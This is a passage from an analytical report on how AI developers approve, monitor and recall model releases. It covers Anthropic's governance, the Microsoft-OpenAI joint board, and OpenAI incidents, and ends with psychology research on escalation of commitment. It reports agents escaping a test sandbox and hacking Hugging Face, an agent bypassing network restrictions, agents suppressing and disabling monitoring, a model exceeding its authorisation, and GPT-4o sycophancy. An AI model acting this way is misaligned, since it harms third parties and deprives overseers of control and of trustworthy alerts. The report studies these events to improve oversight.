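The Trust has a lot of power over Anthropic's board but little over any particular release. It elects and can remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, citing the company's filing for its stock market listing, that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees objected to a model that was already on sale, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. That could work in a long dispute over strategy, but it would be a slow way to deal with a filter that was already failing.

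Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters, including elections for the remaining directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who writes as thezvi, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of its legal powers, though the trustees' role in outside reviews gives them some influence over safety.

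Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives powers to the board as a whole and does not mention this committee, so it is unclear whether the two directors could delay a release as OpenAI's SSC can. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability, which they thought would be a small burden. Version 3.4 of the policy still requires that approval only when marginal risk plays a major role.

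### Who checks Anthropic's decisions

About once a year, Anthropic must hire a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is an audit in the sense used here, but a limited one, because it excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the RSO had received their colleagues' criticism of a Risk Report without considering whether they were right to reject it.

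The policy also requires regular internal reviews, but does not specify who conducts them. Anthropic published the results of one review in October 2024. It had completed a round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but it also judged their severity itself, concluding that each posed minimal risk.

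Outside review of a Risk Report goes further, because it covers the quality of the reasoning and the level of risk. It is compulsory only if the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Crossing the threshold roughly means that AI could replace Anthropic's researchers or has helped to double the pace of progress. Williams and Freund thought the two conditions so narrow that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework".

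Anthropic has since reduced that problem. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review at any time, and the reviewers need its approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work can have a financial interest in Anthropic. The chief executive and the RSO therefore can't block a review the trustees want, or choose a friendly reviewer without the trustees' agreement.

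Whether a review is compulsory can depend on the wording of a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic produced a day apart in November. The safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated 9 November and stated that the model had probably not met the threshold for automated research. On 10 November, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner thought both statements could be true. But review is compulsory when a *model* crosses the threshold, and it is unclear whether a judgement about the whole company counts. The policy makes the RSO responsible for interpreting it, so the RSO could help decide whether a review that would examine their own decisions is compulsory.

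METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already looked at the question in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. With access to a private version of the August report and other internal data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated how much development was speeding up, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The review covered only one part of the Risk Report, but it tested the company's judgement, which a check of procedures would not have done.

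### The board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and builds them into its own products, so a decision to release one affects both companies. Microsoft (2023) described the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board in a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. They set up the board's review processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required such reviews.

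Microsoft and OpenAI jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", such as its use in another product. The board's work included finding out what the model could do. Staff at both companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including through attempts to break the model and outside evaluations where appropriate. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

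Microsoft then conducted its own review to check whether the safeguards in the finished product worked, since a model can behave differently once engineers have put it in a search engine and added filters. This gave Microsoft a chance to catch problems the joint board had missed, although the statement does not make clear whether the same people took part in both reviews. Hard cases could go to the company's Responsible AI Council, chaired by Microsoft's president and chief technology officer.

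OpenAI and Microsoft both stood to gain from the release of OpenAI's models, so the board was less independent than one whose members came from firms with no stake in the outcome. In its description, Microsoft mentioned "reviews" but did not explain whether the board could forbid a release or what happened when the two companies disagreed. Critics later disputed whether the companies had always waited for the board's approval.

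Microsoft called the board's work a "pre-release review process", which places it on the approval side. In Microsoft's example of monitoring, the chatbot Bing Chat, other people did the work. Testers kept trying to break the product after launch, and teams updated their measurements whenever the product or its safeguards changed. If Alder had been a Microsoft product, the rule about updating measurements would have required someone to measure the effects of the changes on days 12 and 25, but not necessarily to report the results to the board.

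It is unclear whether the board still exists. In its statement of 26 October 2023, Microsoft said it expected the process to evolve, and it has since published its own frontier safety framework. Neither company's framework shows whether the board has ended, because the two companies could continue a joint review under a private agreement, alongside OpenAI's own release process.

### How twelve developers' frameworks compare

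*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers in December 2025, including OpenAI and all six companies considered here. It used 65 weighted criteria based on established practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria were grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each of the 780 scores has a written reason and any supporting quotations from the policy.

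Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for risk governance was 20 percent, but a company that adopted the best governance practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 75 percent. This gap between what companies typically promised and the best that any of them promised was larger for governance than for any other area. Developers can therefore improve their governance by copying one another, without waiting for new science.

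Eight of the twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, scored zero on whether they have an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven scored zero on whether they involve internal audit. The study also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

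These scores don't show who approves, monitors or recalls models at Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon or xAI. A zero for a risk officer means the framework did not document that post. A council of managers could still do the same work, as SAG does much of it at OpenAI. The companies may also have revised their frameworks since then; Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they commit to in writing, that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company could earn points for a risk officer whom its executives ignore, and another could lose points for not documenting an auditor who stops launches. Anthropic's 75 percent score shows that it documented the RSO's role in detail. It doesn't show whether one person should both approve releases and oversee compliance,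 or whether the RSO has ever refused a launch that the chief executive wanted.

### Who combines approval and monitoring

In the table, "not stated" means the policy doesn't cover the point. "Unresolved" means the 2023 statement or the study's scores don't settle it, although a company's current framework might.

| Developer and source | Approves | Monitors | Can recall | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
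| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | The chief executive and the RSO; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The RSO oversees implementation; who runs daily monitoring is not stated | Not stated; by inference, the chief executive and the RSO | A third party checks procedure about once a year; outside reviewers examine some Risk Reports; who conducts internal reviews is not stated |
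| Microsoft, 2023 statement | The joint board reviewed the model, then Microsoft reviewed the product; who had the final decision is unresolved | Testers and product teams, in the case of Bing Chat | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 scores | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Meta, 2025 scores | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Amazon, 2025 scores | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
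| xAI, 2025 scores | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

At Anthropic, one officer oversees monitoring and shares the approval of deployments with the chief executive. OpenAI combines the two functions more loosely, through SAG and the SSC. Microsoft described the joint board as reviewing models before release, and assigned other people to monitor Bing Chat afterwards. The scores are not evidence of whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI combine the two functions or separate them.

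## What does the record of past releases show?

The public record is mostly about OpenAI, and it contains more about what went wrong than about who approved the releases. An employee, ordinary users or an outside company often noticed the trouble first. OpenAI can change course, and has withdrawn an update, paused training and shelved a model shortly before its planned release. But none of these cases documents a safety committee approving a model and then ruling on a warning about it, which is when self-review would matter most.

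### A test of GPT-4 without approval

In 2022, before OpenAI had released GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model in India as part of a new version of the Bing search engine, without approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, raised the case in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They wrote that Microsoft first denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pursued the story. The letter relies on the *New York Times*, so it isn't independent confirmation, but Microsoft's reversal is fairly good evidence that the test happened.

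OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test through official channels. According to Windows Central, which relayed reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, an independent director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the *Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, also states that Altman had not told the board. The two accounts probably draw on many of the same sources.

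It is less clear how a model could reach the public without the joint board's approval. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". According to Fortune, users there appear to have used the Bing chatbot months before its strange conversations made headlines in February 2023. Engineers may have put GPT-4 into a test that was already running and seen this as a routine upgrade. Its committee missed the day 12 retraining of Alder, the invented model, in the same way. Even if this guess about GPT-4 is right, it would not excuse anyone, because Microsoft described the joint reviews as covering both a model's first release and its later use in other products.

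The weakness in this case was that Microsoft could give users access to the model without the safety board's consent. The case is sometimes described as the board's failure, but the board could not have been defending its own approval because it had not given any. A developer can reduce the risk of unapproved releases by making approval a technical requirement, so that a product team cannot access a new model until the approving body unlocks it. Changing the board's membership would not have had the same effect.

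Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every case in which a product had bypassed its safety procedures, and to supply a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto. They also quoted OpenAI as indicating that the joint board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Approval is a stronger power than the "reviews" in Microsoft's description, which makes the test in India look more like a breach of the rules than a skipped consultation.

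### One approval reported as three

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

The account comes from insiders, and Altman may have been mistaken about the status of the other two reviews. Either way, the directors had relied on the chief executive to tell them what another body had decided. If they had routinely received the joint board's minutes, they could have spotted the discrepancy the same day. OpenAI has since committed to recording SAG's decisions and reasons, but the directors on the SSC still have to ask for those records.

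Partly because of these episodes, the directors lost trust in Altman, and they dismissed him in November 2023. He soon returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats, according to Warren and Trahan. A board that can only respond to a missed approval by dismissing the chief executive will probably let smaller breaches pass. The SSC can delay a specific release, which gives today's directors a more proportionate option.

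Both problems came to light because individuals looked into them or spoke up. OpenAI later made speaking up easier. It told senators in July 2024 that it had set up an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March for concerns about safety or breaches of the law. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received and how many had reached the directors. The second number matters more here, because if reports go no further than the managers who approved a release, those managers would be judging complaints about their own decision.

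### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. A former employee, quoted by Warren and Trahan, described the safety work before the launch as "rushed and not very solid" and blamed the need to meet a shipping date. An executive who resigned soon after the release complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". These are former employees' judgements, and they don't show that the tests missed a particular danger.

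OpenAI's account of a later update is more useful because it describes a doubt that the company heard and overruled. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, the company explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It released the update on the strength of those results and later called that decision a mistake.

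Users complained quickly, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It promised to consider blocking launches over problems of this kind, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked fine.

Of all the cases, this one comes closest to a full cycle of approval, monitoring and recall. It took three days, which counts against the idea that a company will always refuse to withdraw a release it has approved. But conditions were unusually favourable. Anyone with an account could see the fault, complaints were public, and engineers had a working older version to restore. A leaking filter like Alder's would be harder to see from outside, and restoring an older model might not fix it.

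The case also has little to do with SAG. The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms, so SAG may have had no formal duty to look at a flattering chatbot. OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch, without naming a person or committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the same managers approved the update and then withdrew it. If they did, they reviewed their own decision well.

### The July 2026 incident

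The next case began before any release, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model in July 2026. The test was supposed to run in an isolated environment, but the models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026).

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, and press coverage of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The company moved to contain them that day and announced the incident on 21 July.

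At OpenAI, SAG bases its recommendation on earlier tests of dangerous abilities. The July test went wrong at that earlier stage. Someone must have decided that the test environment was secure enough, but the public accounts do not identify that person or show whether SAG was involved. If SAG was not involved, a rule preventing it from monitoring models it had recommended for release would have made no difference.

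Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported on emails in which staff worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The implications for governance depend on who received the emails. If they went to the people who had approved the test arrangements, those people had to judge a criticism of their own work. If they went to a manager with no authority over testing, the warnings may not have reached anyone who could act on them. The analyst who spent four days finding out who could restrict Alder faced a similar problem.

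### Training pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI then paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to Help Net Security. It later restored a more limited way of running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

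Checking workloads one at a time is a sensible way to restart because it avoids a single vote on whether everything is safe again. But it also requires many small approvals. With researchers waiting to resume, each assessor must decide whether an environment that colleagues judged adequate in June is adequate now. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments, so at least some of the first projects moved could improve the safeguards.

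On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It applied its strictest controls to Astra and kept many of the model's workloads paused until engineers had upgraded the environments. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

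OpenAI launched the model two days after it received the highest danger rating, but the company had suspected the result for almost four weeks and had been tightening its controls throughout. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. On the public evidence, this was a conditional approval, like Alder's with its 5 percent limit, but OpenAI's conditions restrict access and include no known failure rate that would trigger a recall.

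SAG, leadership and the SSC should each have had a part in this release, but the news accounts credit every step to "OpenAI". They do not establish whether SAG had doubts, whether Altman followed its advice, or how closely the SSC reviewed the release beforehand.

A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its network access, and OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September the company had announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. Training resumed on 1 October.

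OpenAI noticed the September problem much sooner than the July one. In July it needed nine days, and a disclosure by the victim, to trace the attack to its own agents. In September its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. The two events differed in scale, and one fast alert may have been luck. Between them, OpenAI changed its monitoring tools and told staff when to pause, but it published no change to the powers of SAG or the SSC. If the improvement is real, better tools and clearer instructions are a more likely cause than better committees.

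### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the plan (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This case is the best evidence that safety findings can stop a launch at OpenAI, and it counts against the claim that the company's reviews are a formality. The model was weeks from release, the company found the problem in its own tests, and no regulator had ordered it to hold the model back.

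The decision to turn the model down is weaker evidence about what happens after approval. Those who made it did not have to admit an earlier mistake, withdraw a product from paying customers or explain why they had missed the fault. They also made it in an unusual month, when the company was already under investigation and had just paused its training. The case doesn't show whether they would have done the same in a quiet year, or whether they would have recalled the model if the same test result had arrived a week after launch.

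It would also help to know who stopped the release. If SAG advised against it and leadership agreed, the ordinary process worked. If leadership wanted to launch and the SSC prevented it, the directors' power has been tested in practice. If Altman cancelled the release on his own, the case mainly shows that he was cautious on that occasion, and a different chief executive might not be.

### California's complaint

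On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July incident and others. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. No court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK reported on the case in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

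Two of the allegations directly concern approval and monitoring. The first is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The second is that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the test environment, and that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The claim about Hugging Face is probably the least disputed, because the state attributes it to OpenAI's own account.

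California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK pointed out that these were cases the company had reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each case was. It also depends on how closely OpenAI monitored its agents, because a company that looks harder for such events will find more of them.

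The state also cites some of OpenAI's later disclosures. In early October, the company reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is a serious problem for any approval that counts monitoring as a safeguard, because a committee can take a month without alerts as evidence that it was right to approve a model when the alerts had been suppressed.

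OpenAI rejects the state's portrayal of the company. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July that included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework to identify agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that, before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on its ability to intervene.

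California and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company has cooperated with the state. California claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, which *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) described as an accusation of obstruction. Pusateri maintains that the company has engaged constructively with the state. Neither claim disproves the other, because OpenAI could have published reports, as it has done, and still withheld other records from investigators.

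The state is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, require the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each proven violation. The changes could matter more than the penalties, because a judge could in principle require specific monitoring or outside supervision. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, and the SSC is a committee of its board. But in the opening of its complaint, the state blames an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, and does not accuse SAG or the SSC of a particular failure.

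### How far the cases support a conclusion

This record gives only limited support for distrusting committees that both approve and monitor deployments, mainly because a safety committee appears in just two rows of the table's second column. In one case, the committee had not approved the test. In the other, the directors heard that it had approved more than it actually had.

| Case | Who approved | Who noticed the problem | What followed |
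|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's approval | An OpenAI employee, who told a director | Microsoft denied the test, then admitted it |
| GPT-4 enhancements, 2022 | The joint board, for one of the three | Helen Toner, a director | The directors lost trust in Altman |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI; no committee named | Some testers before launch, then users | OpenAI restored the older version |
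| Hacking test, July 2026 | Not identified | Hugging Face | OpenAI contained the agents and paused some research |
| Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI; the committees' parts not identified | OpenAI, before release | OpenAI released it with restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Nobody; OpenAI shelved it | OpenAI, in internal tests | The October release did not go ahead |

In a containment failure, a model escapes an environment meant to hold it, and in a detection failure, staff do not notice in time. Weak engineering, too few analysts or a hurried schedule can cause either one, whoever sits on the safety committee. If Pusateri is right that every major laboratory has found similar problems, they have occurred under quite different arrangements, including Anthropic's, where an officer shares the final decision. That would make OpenAI's committee structure a less likely explanation,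 but Pusateri is a spokesman for a company facing a lawsuit and has an obvious reason to describe the problem as universal.

The cases are also a skewed sample. Reporters cover dramatic failures, but a committee that asks for two more weeks of testing and gets them leaves no public trace. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became known because OpenAI had planned an imminent public release. SAG may have stopped other models early, and the people who approved a model may have dismissed other warnings. The six cases can't show how often either happens, because nearly all come from one company and there is no comparison group of developers that separate approval from monitoring.

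In the three cases where a problem reached people outside the normal reporting chain, they learned of it from an employee, a director's own inquiries or the victim of an attack. Even without settling whether its committee is biased, a developer can act on this by sending warnings and records of approvals directly to its directors.

Testing for self-review requires knowing who approved a model, when each of them received the first warning, what they decided, and whether anyone without a stake in the approval disagreed. SAG's records should contain some of this for Astra. California's lawsuit may make part of it public, because each side in a US civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. If the records show that the people who approved the July test also received the early warnings and dismissed them, that would be direct evidence about combining approval with monitoring. If the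 warnings never reached them, OpenAI's first task would be to fix its reporting lines.

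## Does approving a release make a committee a worse judge of it?

Approving a release probably makes a committee a somewhat worse judge of it, but the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. In several experiments, people who chose a course of action later favoured it more than people who inherited the choice. Of two recent attempts to repeat the best-known of these experiments, one found this effect and the other did not. There is no documented case among past AI releases, so the evidence comes mostly from business students, online volunteers and bank executives.

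### Four ways that approval could affect later judgement

On day 40, Alder's committee learns that the filter may be letting through 7 percent of harmful requests, above the limit of 5 percent. The members' earlier vote could affect how they read this warning in at least four ways.

One reason it might is escalation of commitment, the tendency to stand by one's own failing decision, which psychologists usually explain as self-justification. Restricting Alder would mean accepting that the vote to approve it was a mistake, while leaving it on sale lets the members keep believing they were careful.

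The head of product may want to protect her reputation if she has told the chief executive and several large customers that Alder was safe. She could then argue for waiting even if she privately believes that the filter is leaking. Meeting in private might not help much, because experimenters have found people about as likely to escalate their commitment to an earlier decision in private as in public. They may have already absorbed how others would judge them.

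Members may also reuse the assumptions behind the approval, even without a motive to do so. Alder's testers wrote all their attacks in English. If the committee responds to the warning by ordering the same test again, the filter will probably pass again, and everyone will be sincerely reassured. Five new members who relied on the same test would make the same mistake, so replacing members won't solve this problem unless someone also questions the test.

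Finally, members may search selectively for evidence. They might ask for a second sample because the first one showed 7 percent, when they would have accepted 3 percent without question. The experimental support for this is poor. A widely cited 1987 study found that people search for information in a biased way after their decision turns out badly, but Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no such bias in three experiments, including a direct replication of the original. People may still interpret evidence unfairly after finding it, so a committee that asks for all the data will not necessarily read it well.

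### The accountants' rule

The self-review threat in ACCA's code of ethics formalises this concern, and it covers relying on a colleague's earlier judgement as well as one's own. The threat exists before anyone has made a bad judgement, so a critic doesn't have to prove that a particular accountant is biased.

The rule applies only where the new judgement relies on the old one. The committee can check the analyst's count of 14 failures in 200 requests without relying on anything it decided before launch. But its judgement of whether the leak is dangerous rests on its earlier view of who would attack Alder and how. A developer could therefore let the approvers check the count and ask somebody else whether the original view of the danger still holds.

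The rule on colleagues goes further than most of the psychology. In the standard experiment, the comparison group takes over a decision from a colleague in the same imaginary company, and researchers expect this group to judge it more fairly than those who made the decision themselves. The rule treats both groups as compromised. That may still be sensible for accountants, who can share methods, friends and an employer, but the experiments on personal responsibility don't show that colleagues are compromised.

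### Staw's experiment and attempts to repeat it

The standard experiment is in Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Some students chose which division should receive $10 million, while others read that another financial officer had already chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division either recovered or got worse, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

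Staw measured commitment by how much of the new money went to the division that had received the first $10 million. Students who had made the first choice themselves gave that division more than students who had not, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate difference. They gave it the most when it had done badly. This second result made the study famous because it suggested that failure makes people more committed to their own decisions.

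In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They registered their plan in advance and used the original materials. The table gives their figures for how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

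| Results since the first investment | Participant made the first choice | Another officer made the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, and the overall difference, 0.41 standard deviations, was close to Staw's. But unlike Staw's participants, they gave less after bad results than after good ones, and there was no sign that bad results strengthened the effect of responsibility. After bad results, the people who had made the first choice put most of the new money into the other division. They still gave their own choice $1.42 million more than the comparison group did, but the researchers do not list this gap among the statistically supported pairwise differences.

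If Alder's committee behaved like these participants, its members would lean towards their own decision but would still respond to the warning. A large leak would probably persuade them. The bias would matter most when the evidence was borderline, as it is on day 40.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no effect of responsibility. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants invested more in whichever product was doing better, regardless of who had first chosen it. With that many participants, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, so it would probably have detected one as large as 0.41.

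The Polish experiment left out one step of the original, in which participants who made the first choice briefly justified it in writing. Białek and colleagues considered the step irrelevant to the theory and thought it could confuse the results by improving people's memory of the case. But writing down reasons may be part of what commits people to a decision. If so, the original experiment is a closer match for OpenAI's SAG, which has to record its reasons. OpenAI should keep those records anyway, since nobody could audit the decision without them.

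Responsibility also made no detectable difference in another experiment by Dhanda and colleagues. They asked 568 people to imagine a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. Some imagined having made the bet themselves, and others imagined having taken it over from a friend. The experiment did not reproduce an earlier finding that responsibility made people more willing to continue. Neither this bet nor an investment in an imaginary company closely resembles a product recall.

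Personal responsibility is only one of the causes of escalation that researchers have proposed. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, examined causes proposed over more than 35 years. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of more than 160 studies that found strong evidence for another cause, the money and time already spent. New committee members could feel this pressure from their first day, because the developer has already invested in the model.

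### Judging people one has chosen

Investment experiments involve spending more money, whereas a safety committee mainly judges how well something is performing. Research on employee ratings is closer to that task. Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) had some business students choose one of three candidates for promotion and told the others that someone else had made the choice. All 298 students then reviewed two years of disappointing data about the promoted employee and rated that person's performance. Those who had made the choice themselves gave consistently higher ratings.

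The students had the same information about the employee, so better knowledge can't easily explain the difference. A committee reading Alder's logs could make the same mistake by describing a 7 percent failure rate as a promising filter with a few problems.

Schoorman (1988) studied supervisors who rated people they had helped to hire. *The Reciprocal Relationships* summarises research on this question as showing that raters are biased in favour of employees they were responsible for hiring. In a real workplace, though, the higher ratings may be partly deserved, because supervisors can pick people who suit the job. Laboratory experiments help to rule this out. *Hiring and escalation bias in subjective performance evaluations* compared employees whom a manager had hired, had turned down but received anyway, or had played no part in choosing. It found escalation bias by managers in all three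 versions of the experiment.

The comparison with rejected employees matters for committees that vote. A member who opposed Alder's release also has an earlier judgement to defend, and may be too quick to see the day-40 sample as proof that she was right. Giving the monitoring job to whoever voted no would therefore still leave people reviewing their own decisions.

### What happens when the decision-maker leaves

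*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in banks. When a borrower stops paying, the bank must eventually admit that the money is probably lost and write off the loan. The study followed banks over time to see whether they handled bad loans differently after senior managers left. It concluded that turnover among top managers reduced commitment to bad loans, as the theory predicts if the people who had approved the lending were reluctant to give up on it.

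This is the most relevant of the main studies, because the decisions were real and the managers had careers at stake. But it is harder to interpret than an experiment, because a new manager has a reason to write off loans quickly. The losses will look like the predecessor's fault, and later results will look better. Banks with many bad loans may also be more likely to replace their managers. A new safety committee could have the same incentive to restrict models its predecessors approved, and the restrictions would not always be justified.

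Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested two recommended remedies in a working organisation. They found support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first one, but only in some circumstances. They found no support for the other remedy, which was to reduce the risk that a project's failure poses.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, classes a 2022 test of changing the person responsible as having mixed results. In the first of two experiments, the researchers found no evidence of "temporal stability", so any benefit from bringing in a new decision-maker may not last, perhaps because newcomers soon have their own decisions to defend. For example, a monitor who declines to restrict Alder on day 40 will have to review that judgement when the next warning arrives.

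### How a small misreading can change the decision

A modest bias can matter a great deal if the evidence is close to the point at which a committee would act. Suppose a committee releases a model that it believes has a 5 percent chance of having a serious defect. (This 5 percent is different from the limit on Alder's filter.) The members agree in advance to recall the model if their estimate rises above 25 percent. That limit makes sense if they think leaving a defective model on sale is three times as bad as withdrawing a sound one.

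A warning then appears that is eight times as likely in a model with the defect as in one without it. Suppose it appears in 80 percent of defective models and 10 percent of sound ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have the defect, so the warning would appear in 40 defective models and 95 sound ones. About 30 percent of the models with a warning (40 of 135) would therefore have the defect, so the committee should recall the model.

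Now suppose the members persuade themselves that this sort of warning is often a false alarm and would appear for 20 percent of sound models. They are then treating it as only four times more likely to appear for a defective model than for a sound one. The same calculation gives 40 defective models out of 230, or about 17 percent, and the model stays on sale. Nobody has ignored the warning or broken the recall rule, and every member could sincerely say they were more than three times as worried as before.

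The general formula uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

new odds = old odds × strength of the warning

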